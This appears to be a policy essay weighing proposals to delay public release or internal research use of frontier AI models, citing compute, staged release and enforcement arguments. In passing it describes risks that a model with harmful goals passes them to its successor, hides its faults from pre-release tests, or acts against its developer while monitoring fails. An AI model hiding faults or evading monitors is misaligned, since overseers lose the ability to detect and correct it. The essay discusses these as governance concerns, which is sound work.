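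Amodei hoped that slowing development might gain a year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would gain about four months. The agency in Amodei's proposal would probably have to lengthen the wait substantially to gain a year or two.

Extra time also has to go towards something useful. Amodei argues in the September essay that preventing the risks takes time and that capabilities are improving too fast for that work to keep up. In the economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), slowing capabilities research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also exposes society to the risks at each level for longer.

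In Gan's model, a company can move compute from serving customers to safety research without slowing capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 75%, doing this early would lower it to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research. These percentages depend on assumed values, but they are a reason to judge a delay by the safety work a company does during it as well as by its length.

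### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues against delaying general release unless development and internal use slow down too. The main concern is that companies will use an unreleased model to build its successor. If the unreleased model has harmful goals, it may pass them on. A safety test just before the successor's release may come too late, because by then the successor may be able to hide its faults and the company may be under great pressure to release it.

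A large gap also leaves the public and most of the government with an outdated idea of what AI can do. Outside safety researchers have to study weaker models, and a few people inside one company have abilities that nobody else has. The post concedes that giving selected partners access provides some of the benefits of release, but argues that only general release lets society as a whole discover what a model can do.

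The post also describes two advantages of delaying release. A delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, although the effect over several years is less clear. Until the model is released, competitors also can't use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, which would speed up the whole field. The post calls this speedup plausibly the biggest disadvantage of general release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are greater.

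According to the post, several existing laws could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report before they release a frontier model. A company may delay a release to meet such a requirement while its staff keep using the model. The same could happen under any rule that compares a new model with existing ones but applies only to general release.

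### Time for defenders to prepare

For misuse, the best argument for delay is that it gives defenders a head start on attackers, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. Suppose a new model can find 200 serious flaws in widely used software, and the maintainers can fix 50 a month. After three months of early access, 50 flaws would remain for attackers to find. If the developer skips that model and the next one can find 400 flaws, 250 would remain after the same three months. Early access therefore needs to be longer when the jump is larger, and the partners need enough staff to use it.

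*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that defenders are probably at a greater disadvantage to attackers in biology than in cybersecurity, but that it is easier in biology for a model to refuse dangerous questions without hindering defenders. A developer might therefore be able to release a model with strong refusals in biology while its cybersecurity partners are still making repairs.

Staged release can mean two things, and they have opposite effects on the overhang. One is releasing weaker versions of a model first, which splits a large jump into smaller ones. According to *Staged release*, a forum post on the practice, OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each version was at most about three times the size of the last, whereas going straight from the smallest to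 the largest would have been a twelvefold increase.

More recently, staged release has often meant giving the full model to a few users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives defenders time, but the best publicly available model stays the same until general release. A company can also release a weaker model to the public while its partners use the full one.

*Staged release* doubts that small improvements need either form. It says the practice is unnecessary if a developer reliably finds dangerous abilities before release, protects the model against misuse and watches how people use it, but adds that no company seemed to be doing all of this well. For models that might help with misuse more than any other public model, it tentatively suggests that developers at first withhold further training and powerful tools, or limit full access to trusted users. That advice fits a frontier-relative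 rule, because only models with a large enough lead would go through the stages.

### Requiring public release before research use

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would start it only at general release. A company couldn't use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Any delay in releasing a model would then also delay its use in research, giving the company a reason to make it safe for the public quickly.

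Patel's proposal does not require companies to release every model or to release models without safeguards. A company could first train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and even requests for help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it while the company waited. Patel would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards, had been public for long enough.

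Brinton's rule, which limits internal research to publicly released models, has no waiting period. Brinton thinks the rule would make progress more visible without badly hurting companies' revenue or causing the United States to lose its lead over China, but doesn't expect it to slow progress enough by itself.

Both proposals rest on the idea that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. This is convincing if the worry is that the model will act against its developer's intentions. A company that can't trust its monitoring to catch a model helping a customer make a weapon has little reason to trust the same monitoring when the model is changing training data or security software.

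The argument is less convincing for deliberate misuse. A few thousand employees are less likely than hundreds of millions of customers to include someone planning a biological attack, and a company can check who its employees are. A model might therefore be too risky for the public only because of what strangers would ask it to do. Patel proposes releasing a version with strong safeguards, but that works only if the safeguards withstand people who keep trying to get around them.

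AdamYedidia thinks Patel's proposal is a big improvement on Amodei's but doubts that a period of public use without problems would be strong evidence that a model is safe for research. Customers mostly ask for help with their own tasks and don't give the model control over an AI company's systems. A fault that appears only when thousands of copies work together on a training run might never show up in public use.

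### Applying the rule to internal use as well

Limiting internal use as well as release weakens the overhang objection because it slows the progress that builds up during a delay. elifland and romeo distinguish limits on internal use alone from "uniform" limits, which also cover external use. Uniform limits are more relevant to a release rule because they prevent a company from using a model freely in its own research while the public waits.

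The more the rule slows development, the weaker the objection becomes. In the earlier example with one review at a time, the developer gained two points a month and the public jump doubled from four points to eight. The rule would have to halve the developer's pace to bring the jump back to four. Suppose superintelligence were a year away and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate. The same progress would then take 491 days instead of 365, so the average pace would fall by about a quarter. At that pace, the developer in the example would gain about one and a half points a month, and the public jump would be about six points.

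A 60-day wait would therefore remove roughly half of the extra jump in this example. A longer wait would remove more, and so would letting the developer submit each model before the previous review finishes. The second option is less burdensome, since it only requires more reviewers.

Another reason to cover internal use is that, according to the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A rule that affects only general release does nothing about this, and it could increase the risk by keeping capable models inside companies for longer.

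Enforcement would be harder, however, because a regulator can easily see whether a company has released a model, but not whether its researchers are using one in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that verifying limits on internal use requires auditors to check how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise, the company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips. The compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose would help with this even if the rule set no limit on compute.

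The wait could also interfere with safety work. Staff sometimes discover a model's faults by using it for real tasks, and a company may want its best model to help with safety research. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that internal use may help a company assess its models, but favors trying them first in settings where less could go wrong. A rule could allow safety testing during the wait, as annawang suggests, provided auditors can distinguish it from capabilities research.

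Holding back models may also let foreign competitors catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research, since extra compute can run more AI researchers and experiments. The advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not.

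The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That makes a wait of a few months easier to defend as a national policy. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.
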